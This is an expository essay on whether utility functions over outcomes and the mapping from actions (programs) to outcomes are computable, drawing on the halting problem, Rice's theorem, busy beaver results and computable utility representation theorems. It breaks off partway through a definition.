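# Computability of utility functions over outcomes and of the mapping from actions to outcomes

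## What are the two functions, and what does it mean to compute them?

An agent that chooses by consequences relies on two functions: a utility function, which gives the value of each outcome, and a mapping from actions to outcomes, which gives the outcome of each action. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, have examined the first at length but mostly take the second as given, starting their analysis from a list of the available acts and their possible results. We can ask of either function whether any program computes it. This question belongs to computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can work out. The utility function can be computable when the mapping from actions to outcomes is not. Even if both are computable, there may be no program that finds the best action.

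This matters for any agent that reasons by computation, because it cannot evaluate a function that no program computes. At best, it can approximate the function or find a way to do without it.

### Outcomes, utilities and programs

An outcome is whatever the agent's preferences are about. It can be the output of a program, the entire history of a world, or a final state, such as the position at the end of a game. A preference ordering ranks the outcomes. Given any two, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, and an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A utility function U assigns each outcome a real number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild writes it in the standard way as u : X → ℝ, where X is the set of outcomes and ℝ is the set of real numbers.

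An agent will run one of five small programs. Each program either prints a single positive whole number and halts, or runs forever and prints nothing. The agent wants a large number but doesn't care about any increase beyond 100, so a printed number n has utility n up to 100, and every larger number has utility 100. Printing nothing has utility 0.

| Program | What the code does | Outcome | Utility |
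|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prints 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | Adds the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and prints the sum | 55 | 55 |
| C | Subtracts 5 from 60 and prints the result | 55 | 55 |
| D | Tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches a number whose fifth power is the sum of four positive fifth powers, then prints that number | 144 | 100 |
| E | Tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches a number whose cube is the sum of two positive cubes, then prints that number | nothing | 0 |

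D and E look almost alike. D halts because 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, an equation nobody knew until a computer search found it in 1966. E never halts because no positive cube is the sum of two other positive cubes, which is one case of Fermat's last theorem.

Many sets of numbers would give the same ranking. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for the outputs 3, 55 and 144, for example, put them in the same order as the table does. The distances between utilities start to matter when the agent faces gambles, which are probability distributions over outcomes. In the standard theory, as Lopez-Wild sets it out, the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The 55 in the table therefore means that the agent is indifferent between a certain output of 55 and a gamble that yields 144 with probability 0.55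 and nothing with probability 0.45. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, and that this function is fixed except for its zero point and unit.

The second function is the outcome map, eval for short. It goes from actions to outcomes, and here the actions are programs: eval(B) = 55 and eval(D) = 144. Applying U to the result gives the composition U∘eval, read "U after eval", which is the value of a program:

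U∘eval(D) = U(eval(D)) = U(144) = 100.

U and U∘eval are easy to confuse because both return utilities, but U takes an outcome, while U∘eval takes the code that produces it. U needs no information about that code. B and C contain different instructions but print the same number, so U∘eval must give them the same value. An agent that preferred C for its shorter code would have a preference about programs, which this U cannot express.

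### Judging, predicting and finding

In ordinary speech, "knowing what to do" covers three different tasks. Judging is working out how good an outcome is, or how two outcomes compare. Predicting is working out an action's outcome. Finding is coming up with an action whose outcome is good, ideally the best available.

In the example, judging is trivial because a program only has to compare a number with 100. Predicting is easy for A, B and C, takes only more time for D, and requires a theorem for E.

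An agent can sometimes find a best program without predicting what every program will do. Suppose it runs all five programs side by side, one step of each in turn. A, B and C finish almost at once, and the best result so far is 55. If the agent waits long enough, D prints 144. The agent can stop there, even though it hasn't predicted what E will do, because no outcome has a utility above 100. Without D, B and C would be the best programs, but running the programs would never show this, since E might still print something larger at the next step. The agent would then have to predict what E will do, and it would need the fact about cubes to do so.

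If the agent may write its own program, it can write "Print 100", which is as good as any program can be, without considering D or E. So finding a best action is sometimes much easier than predicting outcomes. It can also be harder than predicting outcomes and judging them together. Some games with computable rules and a checkable winner have a winning strategy that no program can carry out.

### What a program can do with a function

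A Turing machine is an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It follows a finite table of rules as it reads and writes symbols, one at a time, on a tape of unlimited length. Given enough time, it can compute anything an ordinary computer can, and logicians generally accept that it can also do any calculation a person could do by following rules.

The machine works on strings of symbols, so actions and outcomes must be encoded as strings. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Key Computability Concepts*, a set of course notes in logic, illustrates this with a computer that directs defensive missiles. Its instruments can distinguish only finitely many classes of trajectory, so each class can be given a number. Each instruction to the missiles can also be given a number, and the computer's problem becomes a problem about numbers. The choice of code matters a good deal for outcomes that unfold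 over infinite time.

A function is total computable if a single program halts with the right answer on every input. U is total computable in the example. Its program returns 100 when given 144, and 0 when given a special mark for "nothing". A partial computable function's program may run forever on some inputs, and the function is undefined on those inputs. The map from programs to printed numbers, eval, is partial computable. A program can compute it by running the code it is given and copying whatever that code prints. This gives 144 on D after a while, but it never gives anything on E, so eval is undefined there.

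One could instead count "nothing" as an outcome, as the table does. Then eval is a total function, meaning it has a value for every program, but it is no longer computable. A program that computed it would determine, for every program, whether it ever halts, and Turing proved that no program can do this. Uncomputability arises only when a single program must handle infinitely many cases. For the five programs alone, eval is computable, because a program can look up each outcome in the table.

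There are several grades between computable questions and hopeless ones. A question is semidecidable if a program confirms every "yes" but may run forever on a "no". The standard example is "Does this program halt?", because we can run the program and report "yes" if it halts. This method eventually returns "yes" for D but never returns an answer for E. Older books call the corresponding sets "recursively enumerable" and computable functions "recursive". In the 1990s, the logician Robert Soare argued for replacing "recursive" with "computable". The term "computably enumerable", which he described then as recently introduced, has since become common.

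A utility can be a real number with an endless decimal expansion, which no program can finish printing. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) gives the usual solution, which is to call a real-valued U computable if a single program can take a description of any outcome and any error margin ε greater than zero, print a fraction within ε of the outcome's true utility, and halt. For example, if the agent valued each printed number at its square root, the output 55 would have utility 7.41619…, and the program, given a margin of 0.01, could print 7.42 and halt.

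That definition guarantees a known margin of error. For a lower semicomputable function, a program produces estimates that never decrease and that approach the true value from below, but we never know how far away they still are. U∘eval in the example is lower semicomputable because we can start with an estimate of 0 for every program, run the program, and replace the 0 with the utility of the number it prints, if it prints one. The estimate for D jumps from 0 to 100 at some point. The estimate for E stays at 0, which is correct from the start, but we can never tell from the estimates alone that it is final.

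If we change one entry so that printing nothing is worth 10, the agent prefers no output to a very small number. The same procedure, starting from an estimate of 10, still reaches the right value for all five programs, but A's estimate has to drop from 10 to 3. Starting lower does not help, because raising E's estimate all the way to 10 would require knowing that E will never print a small number. This version of U∘eval is only limit-computable, which means that a computable sequence of guesses converges to the right value, but the guesses may go up or down along the way and nothing indicates when they have reached it. Every computable function is lower semicomputable, and every lower semicomputable function is limit-computable, but neither converse holds.

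### The exchange of 2020

The question of which function should be computable took its present form in the comments under Demski's post on the forum LessWrong. The post argues against the view that a rational agent's preferences must come from a computable utility function on complete descriptions of the world.

One commenter thought computability too strong a requirement for a utility function and proposed "enumerable" instead. In the commenter's example, an agent is about to see the source code of a running machine and gains 2 utilons, or units of utility, if the machine eventually halts. A second commenter asked what "enumerable" could mean for a real-valued function. One candidate was approximation from below, in which estimates can only rise. But if a machine can produce utility by halting, it can presumably also destroy utility by halting, and approximation from below cannot handle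 both. The second commenter therefore thought limit-computability would be enough, since it allows estimates to rise and fall as long as they converge, but doubted that anyone had to accept such utility functions as legitimate. The first commenter had in mind something stronger, modeled on logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute.

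The second commenter then suggested that the two were talking about different things, and wrote down two functions, U : O → ℝ and eval : M → O, where O is the space of outcomes and M is the space of Turing machines. The second commenter had been using "utility function" to mean U, while the first seemed to mean U∘eval.

The first commenter held that U should be computable but eval need not be, using "computable" to mean total, with an answer in finite time for every input. The second held that eval is computable by its nature, though perhaps only as a partial function, since "computation is the only thing Turing machines do". The second commenter added that anyone who insists on counting non-halting as an outcome should represent it as the limit of partial information rather than as an explicit label.

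For the five programs, that proposal replaces the label "nothing" with a growing record. The outcome of E becomes an endless row of blanks, one for each step of the run, and the outcome of D becomes a long row of blanks followed by 144. A program can write out either row as it runs the code, and in that sense eval is now computable on every program. But the uncomputable step has moved to U, which now takes a row as input and must distinguish an endless run of blanks from one that has not ended yet, and no finite stretch of the row is enough to do that.

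The second commenter accepted that at least one of U and eval is uncomputable for any agent that is not indifferent to everything. This follows from a slight generalisation of Rice's theorem, a result about which properties of a program's behaviour can be decided from its code. Under the generalisation, any computable function that assigns values to all Turing machines based only on what they do must give them all the same value. But the second commenter asked why anyone would want to assign utilities to Turing machines.

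The first commenter answered by imagining an agent who stands outside a universe and whose every action causes that universe to run a particular Turing machine. The commenter saw acting in the ordinary world as analogous, because it also shifts the world toward some outcomes and away from others. Treating U as the computable function then means claiming that it is easier to judge how much you like an outcome than to work out which actions would bring it about. In the commenter's example, a person looking at a Go board can check whether the position is a win for one side, a win for the other, or unfinished. But if told that a winning strategy exists from an unfinished position, the person will struggle to choose a move that preserves it, and can do little more than calculate a short way ahead and guess the rest. The commenter thought that people in general are much better at working out which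 outcomes they want than how to get them.

The Go player's difficulty is in finding an action that leads to a desired outcome, and the commenter's second question is also about this. The function eval instead maps a given action to its outcome, which is simple in Go because the rules determine the position that follows any move.

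## Can a program rank outcomes when no program can predict them?

When an agent's actions are programs, a program can rank their possible outputs by comparing numbers, but no program can determine, for every action, what the output will be or whether there will be one. This follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, and it affects almost every utility function that depends on what programs output.

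### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program halts on a given input. No program solves it in every case. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give the usual proof, which starts by supposing that some program H solves it. We can then write a program q that takes the code of any program p as its input and runs H to determine whether p halts on its own code. If H returns "yes", q goes into an endless loop. If H returns "no", q halts at once.

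If q halts when run on its own code, then H must have returned "no", which means that q doesn't halt. If q doesn't halt, then H must have returned "yes", which means that q does halt. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

Deciding whether a program halts is no easier when the program takes no input, as in the agent's example. We can write p's input into its code to get a program without input that halts exactly when p halts on that input. An algorithm that decides halting for all programs without input could therefore be used to decide it for all programs.

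Hamkins and Nenu point out that this result isn't in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks usually credit it to that paper. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a real number, and the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. He did prove that no program can decide whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol, and this problem is easy to translate into the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since his paper contains the ideas the proof needs.

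### From halting to utilities

Halting is only one property of a program's behaviour. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result to almost all the others. He studied programs that list sets of whole numbers. He proved that if a property, such as containing the number 7, holds for some of these sets but not others, then no program can decide from a listing program's code whether the set it lists has that property. He concluded that there is no general method for getting any information about the set from the code, although special methods will exist for particular programs. Fermat's last theorem provides such a method for program E, which searches for a cube that is the sum of two cubes, but it doesn't help with most other programs.

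Utilities are real numbers, so we need the real-valued form of Rice's theorem, which the second commenter cited in the 2020 exchange. Suppose V is a total computable function that gives every program a real value. Suppose also that V depends only on output, so two programs that print the same number have the same value, and so do any two programs that never halt. Then V gives every program the same value.

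To prove this, take a program L that loops forever, and suppose that some program p has a different value from L. Let δ be the distance between V(p) and V(L). For any program T, we can write a program, "T then p", that runs T, discards its output, and then does what p does.

- If T halts, "T then p" prints what p prints, so its value is V(p).
- If T never halts, "T then p" never gets as far as p and prints nothing, so its value is V(L).

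Because V is computable, a program can estimate the value of "T then p" to within δ/3. The estimate will be within δ/3 of V(p) if T halts and within δ/3 of V(L) if it doesn't. These ranges don't overlap, because V(p) and V(L) are δ apart, so comparing the estimate with a fixed fraction between the two ranges shows whether T halts. This procedure works for every T, so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Therefore no program can have a different value from L.

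For example, suppose a program could compute the values in the five-program example, where printing 100 is worth 100 and printing nothing is worth 0. Let T check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the famous open problems of mathematics and reports that a Turing machine with only 25 states can carry out the search. The program "run T, then print 100" is worth 100 if the conjecture is false and 0 if it is true, so estimating its value to within 33 would show whether the conjecture is true.

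The proof assumes only that the agent values some output differently from no output at all, so making U simpler doesn't help. Even if U is 1 when a program prints any number and 0 when it prints nothing, no program can compute the value of every program.

### How far from computable are the values?

The answer depends on where "no output" ranks. Suppose that an output n is worth 1 − 2^(−n), so 1 is worth 1/2 and 2 is worth 3/4, and that never halting is worth 0. The outcomes are trivial to rank because larger numbers are better and any number is better than none. As in the five-program example, the value of a program is lower semicomputable, because an estimate can start at 0 and never has to fall.

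Even so, no program can confirm every true claim that one program is better than another. "Print 1" is worth 1/2. For any program T, "Run T, then print 2" is worth 3/4 if T halts and 0 if it doesn't, so "Print 1" is better exactly when T never halts. A program that could confirm every true claim of this kind could therefore confirm that T never halts whenever that is true. Running T at the same time would confirm that T halts whenever it does. One of the two procedures would always return an answer, so together they would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

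Now suppose that never halting is worth 1/2, and that programs can also print 0, which the formula values at 0. Outputs can then be better or worse than no output. Two programs are enough to show what changes:

| Program | Value if T halts | Value if T never halts |
|---|---|---|
| Run T, then print 3 | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| Run T, then print 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Estimates that only rise towards the true value are no longer possible. The true value of "run T, then print 0" is 0 if T halts and 1/2 if it never halts. Rising estimates would therefore eventually exceed 1/4 if, and only if, T never halts. We could then confirm non-halting as well as halting, which is impossible. Estimates that only fall are impossible too, because for "run T, then print 3" an estimate below 3/4 would prove that T never halts.

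The values are still limit-computable, as they were when printing nothing was worth 10. The agent can start with a guess of 1/2 and revise it at most once, if the program prints a number. While the program is running, the agent can't tell whether it will need to revise, so it may have to act on a guess about whether the program will halt.

### The best program of a given length

An agent doesn't need to know the value of every program if it can find a good one some other way. In the five-program example, an agent that could write its own program could just write "Print 100", because larger numbers were worth no more. Suppose instead that larger outputs are always better and that the agent may only use programs of at most n characters. There are finitely many of these, so there is a best one as long as n is large enough for at least one of them to print a number. The best program will usually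 calculate its number rather than write it out as a row of nines, because a short program can calculate a number with far more digits than the program has characters.

No program can find, for every n, the program of at most n characters that prints the largest number. Suppose some program F could. We could then write a program that uses F to find the best program of at most 2,000 characters, runs it, adds 1 to the number it prints, and prints the result. If F and these extra instructions take up 1,000 characters, our program is within the 2,000-character limit but prints a larger number than any program within that limit can print. This is a contradiction, so F cannot exist. If F is longer, we can choose a larger n. Writing n into the program takes only as many characters as n has digits, so for a large enough n the program is shorter than n characters.

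Tibor Radó turned this idea into a game for Turing machines in 1962, to give very simple examples of functions that no program can compute. As Blanchard and colleagues explain it, the game includes every machine that has n states and uses only the symbols 0 and 1, and each machine starts on a tape of zeros. Among the machines that halt, the winner is the one that leaves the most 1s on its tape, and Σ(n) is that number of 1s. A second function, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes. Both are known as busy beaver functions. No program computes S, because a machine with n states that is still running after S(n) steps will never halt, so anyone who could compute S could solve the halting problem.

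S(n) is a fixed number for each n, and mathematicians have worked out that S(1), S(2), S(3) and S(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. From then on, an agent that wanted the longest finite run from five states could have chosen the best machine, but it could not have known that the machine was the best, because nobody had shown that the machines still running would never halt. In 1990, Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that it was the best.

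Blanchard and colleagues, most of whom have no academic affiliation, proved in 2024 that S(5) = 47,176,870 and Σ(5) = 4,098. They collaborated online and checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. They reduced almost 17 trillion five-state machines to 181,385,789 and determined whether each one halts. Their programs recognised whole families of machines that never halt, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of the 13 settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

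Blanchard and colleagues doubt that the same approach will get much further. Some six-state machines appear to encode hard problems in mathematics, and the longest-running one known to halt takes more than 2^2^...^2 steps, where the number of twos is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's the axioms are not strong enough to prove this, and so not strong enough to prove the value of S(748). Judging is equally easy however many states the machines have, because it only requires comparing two whole numbers.

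### Is "never halts" an outcome?

All these examples treat "never halts" as an outcome with its own utility. One can object that no machine could ever receive this outcome as an input, because an observer watching a program that never halts only ever sees that it hasn't halted yet. The second commenter's proposal avoids this difficulty by replacing the label "never halts" with an endless row of symbols, which makes eval computable but moves the uncomputable step to U.

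To prove that U is now uncomputable, suppose that a program did compute it from such rows, where an output n is worth 1 − 2^(−n) and never halting is worth 0. Given an endless row of blanks and an error margin of 1/8, the program must return an estimate of at most 1/8 and halt after reading finitely many blanks, say 1,000. Given a row of 1,000 blanks followed by a 3, it reads the same symbols and returns the same estimate, but this row is worth 7/8, so the estimate misses by more than the allowed margin. Demski makes the general point in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that a program reads only finitely many symbols of an outcome before it halts, so the rest can make almost no difference to its answer.

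This argument doesn't involve the halting problem. More computing power would not help, because the first 1,000 blanks simply don't contain the answer.

We could add information by giving U the code that produces the row. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, found that the information a program adds to the infinite object it computes is an upper bound on the object's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the object. In principle, such a bound is enough to settle whether a row will stay blank. If we know that the row comes from a machine with at most five states, we can be sure after 47,176,870 blanks that no number will follow. In general, though, the busy beaver function S gives the number of blanks we need, and no program computes S.

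| How we write down an outcome | eval | U | U∘eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a number or the label "never halts" | not computable | computable | not computable |
| As an endless row, with a number if the program prints one | computable | not computable | not computable |
| As the code that produces it | computable | not computable | not computable |

The last column is the same for every representation of outcomes. If eval and U were both computable under some representation, a program could compute U∘eval by applying eval and then U, which is impossible by the real-valued form of Rice's theorem. The choice of representation only determines which of the two functions is uncomputable, so both commenters were right about eval, given how each of them represented outcomes. The label better describes what the agent cares about, while the row better describes what anyone could observe.

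The objection is stronger if the agent can exclude programs that never halt. If it knows that all its options halt, it can run each one and compare the results. A deadline also works, because Rice's theorem applies only to what a program finally outputs. The online article *Rice's theorem* points out that we can tell whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps.

But a guarantee of halting only helps when the outcome is a single output. Many agents act repeatedly, and the outcome is a history with no last step. Rice proved that his theorem also holds in a similar case, where programs return an answer on every input and list sets through those answers. It is still impossible to decide any property that only some of these sets have.

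If programs can produce endless output, their values can even fail to be limit-computable, meaning that no computable sequence of guesses converges to the right value for every program. Turing's main question in 1936 was whether a given machine prints infinitely many digits. Hamkins and Nenu note that this question is strictly harder than the halting problem. Their example is a program that searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, and prints another digit for every pair it finds. Whether it prints infinitely many digits depends on whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which they describe as an open question. If an agent valued endless output at 1 and everything else at 0, its values would not be limit-computable, because converging guesses can settle only questions that a solution to the halting problem would let us answer.

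### Policies that always act

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves a related result about agents that always choose their next action in finite time. The paper studies rewards that encourage an agent to explore its environment. It compares policies, which are rules that give the next action for every history, by the evidence they collect.

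On their definition, one policy is at least as informative as another if its history can eventually substitute for the other's. More exactly, for any number of steps n and any error margin, there must be a procedure, possibly randomized, that turns a long enough history of the first policy into an imitation of the second policy's first n steps. The procedure must give the imitated histories the right probabilities, to within the margin, in every possible world, without using information about which world is the actual one.

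Proposition J.1 in the paper concerns two possible worlds, which differ only in a hidden bit that is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The agent has two actions. Waiting always returns 0, and revealing returns the hidden bit. Let W be the policy that always waits, and let R be the policy that reveals at the first step and waits from then on. Let J be any function that gives each policy a real-valued score and meets two conditions:

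- If one policy is at least as informative as another, its score is at least as high.
- The score of R is higher than the score of W.

The proposition is that no single program can approximate the score of every total computable policy to any requested precision. Given the policy's code and any whole number n, such a program would have to return a fraction within 2^(−n) of the policy's score. A policy is total computable if its code returns the next action in finite time for every finite history. The scoring program may do anything when given other code.

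The proof builds a policy from any program e. At step t, the policy simulates the first t steps of e. If e has halted by then and the policy hasn't yet revealed the bit, the policy reveals it. Otherwise it waits. Each decision requires simulating only t steps, so the policy always acts in finite time, whether or not e ever halts.

If e never halts, the policy waits forever and is the same as W. If e halts, the policy eventually reveals the bit, and from then on it is exactly as informative as R, because a procedure can turn either history into the other by moving the bit to the right step. By the first condition, equally informative policies must have equal scores, so the policy's score is J(R) if e halts and J(W) if it doesn't. If a program could estimate scores to any accuracy, we could use it to solve the halting problem. We would estimate J(R) and J(W) precisely enough to tell them apart,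 then estimate the policy's score closely enough to see which of the two it equals.

For example, let e be the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and let W score 0 and R score 1. We can calculate what the policy will do at any step, and both worlds are simple. But the policy's score is 1 if the conjecture is false and 0 if it is true.

The result depends heavily on the first condition, which means that J cannot penalise delay. A policy that reveals the bit at step 1,000 must score the same as one that reveals it at step 1. Suppose instead that revealing the bit at step 1 scored 1/2, and the score halved with each later step. This score doesn't meet the condition, and it is easy to compute because a policy that hasn't revealed the bit in the first ten steps must score less than 1/1,000.

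The proposition also doesn't make it hard to choose a policy. Viteri and colleagues point out that revealing the bit immediately is clearly good enough in this example, and that for some scores a program may still be able to produce estimates that rise towards the true value. An agent could therefore pick R and be certain that no policy is more informative, even though it has no general way to compute the other policies' scores.

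## When can a preference over outcomes be computed?

Judging outcomes was easy when they were whole numbers and the agent wanted large ones, but it can be harder when they are real quantities or gambles. A program can compute a preference in two ways. It can determine which of any two outcomes is better or whether they tie, or it can calculate a utility for each outcome. The ordering is decidable if some program always halts with the right comparison. On a set that a program can list, every decidable ordering has a computable utility function, but some computable utility functions give orderings that aren't decidable.

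### Outcomes that a program can list

Any preference ordering over a finite set of outcomes is computable, even if nobody knows what the ordering is, because a program can store it as a table. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and coffee to tea otherwise. One of two short tables is correct for this agent, so some program computes the preference, although we don't know which one.

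A table can't cover infinitely many outcomes, but a program can still assign utilities if it can list the outcomes one by one and compare any two of them. For example, an agent sends climbers up a mountain and ranks the results by how many return. The money left over breaks ties, except that it makes no difference if nobody returns. The program goes through the list and gives each outcome a fraction:

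- The first outcome gets 0.
- An outcome that ties with an earlier one gets the same number.
- An outcome better than all the earlier ones gets the highest number so far plus 1, and an outcome worse than all of them gets the lowest number so far minus 1.
- Any other outcome gets the number halfway between its nearest neighbours.

| Outcome | Climbers who return | Dollars left | Place among the earlier outcomes | Utility |
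|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | none to compare | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | best | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | between 1 and 2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 90 | between 1 and 3 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0 | 400 | worst | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 20 | tied with 5 | −1 |

The program can always find a number for the next outcome, because there is another fraction between any two fractions. It never has to change a number it has already assigned. To find the utility of any outcome, it goes down the list until it reaches that outcome.

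A simpler formula, such as 1,000 points per climber and 1 point per dollar, would get this ordering wrong, because it would rank one climber and 1,500 dollars above two climbers and no money. The method doesn't need a formula as long as it can compare outcomes correctly. But the numbers it assigns depend on the order of the list, so we can't use the 1/4 in the table to work out which gambles the agent would accept.

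If a program returns every utility as an exact fraction, we can also compute the ordering from the utilities, because comparing two fractions always takes finitely many steps.

### Why ties are harder than strict preferences

This no longer works when utilities are real numbers that a program can only estimate. Take any program T that needs no input. Let outcome a have utility 2^(−t) if T halts at step t and 0 if T never halts, and let outcome b have utility 0.

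We can estimate the utility of a to within 2^(−k) by running T for k steps. If T halts at some step t, we print 2^(−t). Otherwise we print 0, which is wrong by less than 2^(−k) because T, if it halts at all, halts after step k.

The same procedure works for every T, so the utility function is computable on the whole set containing b and a separate outcome a for each T. But the agent is indifferent between a and b exactly when T never halts, so a program that could always determine whether the agent is indifferent between two outcomes would solve the halting problem.

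Strict preference is semidecidable for any computable utility function. To check whether x is better than y, we estimate both utilities with smaller and smaller error margins, and stop when the estimate for x is higher by more than the two margins combined. This eventually happens if x is better, but if the utilities are equal, the check runs forever. We can therefore confirm that two outcomes differ in utility, but no general method can confirm that they tie.

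The undecided difference can be extremely small. Suppose T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Computer searches have found none up to 4 × 10^18, and T needs at least one step for each even number, so the utility of a is either 0 or less than 2^(−10^18). An agent that can ignore differences of up to some fixed ε > 0 can avoid this problem by estimating each utility to within ε/4. If the estimates differ by more than ε/2, it knows which outcome is better. Otherwise the utilities differ by at most ε, and it can choose either outcome.

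### Preferences over real quantities

When outcomes involve real quantities, some complete and transitive orderings have no utility function, computable or not. For example, an agent might rank bundles of food by their weight of rice and use the weight of beans only to break ties. This ordering is called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary.

If this agent had a utility function, then for every weight of rice r, the bundle with r kilograms of rice and 1 kilogram of beans would have a higher utility than the bundle with the same rice and no beans, and there would be a fraction between the two utilities. The gaps for different weights of rice wouldn't overlap, so each weight would need its own fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so the agent can't have a utility function. *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* (Varma, 1989) criticises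 a finance textbook by Fama and Miller for claiming that comparability and transitivity guarantee a utility function.

The climbing agent's ordering is lexicographic too, but it has a utility function because climbers and dollars come in whole numbers. The general condition is that some countable set of reference outcomes must be dense in the ordering (Varma, *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, 1989). This means that whenever the agent prefers x to y, some reference outcome lies between them or ties with one of them.

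Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, proved a computable version of the existence result for bundles of goods whose amounts a program can calculate to any accuracy. They call a preference computable if some program, given codes for the amounts in bundles x and y, confirms that x is strictly better than y whenever this is true. The program doesn't have to recognise ties. Under this definition, every computable preference has a computable utility function, and every computable utility function gives a computable preference.

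Their proof modifies the method for the climbing expedition so that it never has to detect a tie. If the agent is indifferent between all bundles, a constant utility function will do. Otherwise the construction has three steps:

1. A program lists reference bundles whose amounts are fractions. It adds a bundle only after confirming that the bundle is strictly better or strictly worse than each one already listed. The list is built so that there is a reference bundle strictly between any two bundles of different rank.
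2. The program gives each reference bundle a fraction between 0 and 1, in the right order, and eventually uses all of these fractions. Every comparison finishes because no two reference bundles tie.
3. To find the utility of a new bundle x, the program compares x with all the reference bundles in parallel. A reference bundle that proves better than x gives an upper limit on the utility of x, and one that proves worse gives a lower limit. The program stops when the two limits are close enough.

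If x ties with a reference bundle, that comparison may never finish. The utility of x can still be computed, because comparisons with bundles slightly better and slightly worse than x do finish, and they make the upper and lower bounds on its utility converge.

Richter and Wong first show that whenever x is better than y, some bundle is worse than x and better than y. They suppose that there is no such bundle. Then every bundle on the straight line from x to y is either better than y or worse than x, but not both. They repeatedly halve the line, each time keeping the half whose ends are of different kinds, and this leads to a single bundle z with bundles of both kinds arbitrarily close to it. But z is itself of one kind, and all bundles close enough to it are then of the same kind, which is a contradiction.

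This argument depends on continuity, meaning that if x is better than y, it stays better after any small enough change to either bundle. Traditional theorems about utility functions assume continuity, but Richter and Wong show that it follows from computability.

The rice-and-beans ordering isn't continuous. With equal amounts of rice, the bundle with more beans is better, but adding any amount of rice to the other bundle, however small, reverses the preference. The ordering is therefore not computable. A program would have to confirm that two amounts of rice are exactly equal before it could compare the beans. If we allow only computable amounts, there are only countably many bundles, so the ordering has a utility function, but that function isn't computable. Richter and Wong hold in *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality* that nobody can use a preference they can't compute,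 which is a separate claim from the theorem.

A consumer's purchases can sometimes be explained by a computable preference. A purchase reveals that the consumer prefers the chosen bundle to any other bundle they could have afforded. The strong axiom of revealed preference forbids cycles, such as revealing a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x. If we observe purchases at finitely many combinations of prices and income, all in computable amounts, and the consumer always spends their whole income, the axiom guarantees that some computable utility function explains the purchases.

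When there are infinitely many combinations, a consumer's purchases can all be computable and satisfy the axiom even though no computable utility function explains them. Richter and Wong give an example, due to Hurwicz and Richter, in which the purchases show that the consumer prefers x to y, and y to each combination in a sequence that converges to x. Any utility function that explained these purchases would have to jump at x, so it would be discontinuous and therefore not computable.

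*Computable preference and utility* (*Journal of Mathematical Economics*, 1999), a later article by the same authors, gives a representation theorem that doesn't involve gambles, so the utilities it produces only rank the bundles.

### Measuring utility with gambles

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives utilities that also predict choices between gambles, if the agent's preferences meet three conditions. Below, "a mixture of P and R" means a gamble that gives P with some probability and R otherwise.

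- **Ordering:** The agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences are transitive.
- **Independence:** Mixing P and Q with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers, as long as P and Q keep some chance of occurring.
- **The Archimedean condition:** If Q is strictly between P and R, then some mixture of P and R is worse than Q and some other mixture is better. This means that no gamble is infinitely better or worse than another.

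In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) verified the theorem using Lean 4, a program for checking mathematical proofs. But a proof that a function exists doesn't always show how to compute it. The standard proof takes a bad gamble R and a good gamble S, and defines the utility of P as the probability of S in the mixture of R and S that the agent considers exactly as good as P. Lopez-Wild points out that the proof shows there is exactly one such probability but gives no way to compute it. Testing mixtures one by one for a tie wouldn't work, because there is no general way to confirm ties.

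Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (*Synthese*, 2025) solves this problem for a large class of preferences. The outcomes can be real numbers or infinite sequences, as long as there is a list of simple outcomes that approximate all the others and a program can compute the distance between any two outcomes on the list. For the real numbers, the simple outcomes can be fractions. A simple gamble has finitely many simple outcomes, each with a fraction as its probability. Simple gambles can approximate any other gamble, including a normal distribution.

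Lopez-Wild calls a preference "computable continuous" if it meets two requirements:

- If the agent strictly prefers one gamble to another, a small enough change to either gamble doesn't reverse the preference.
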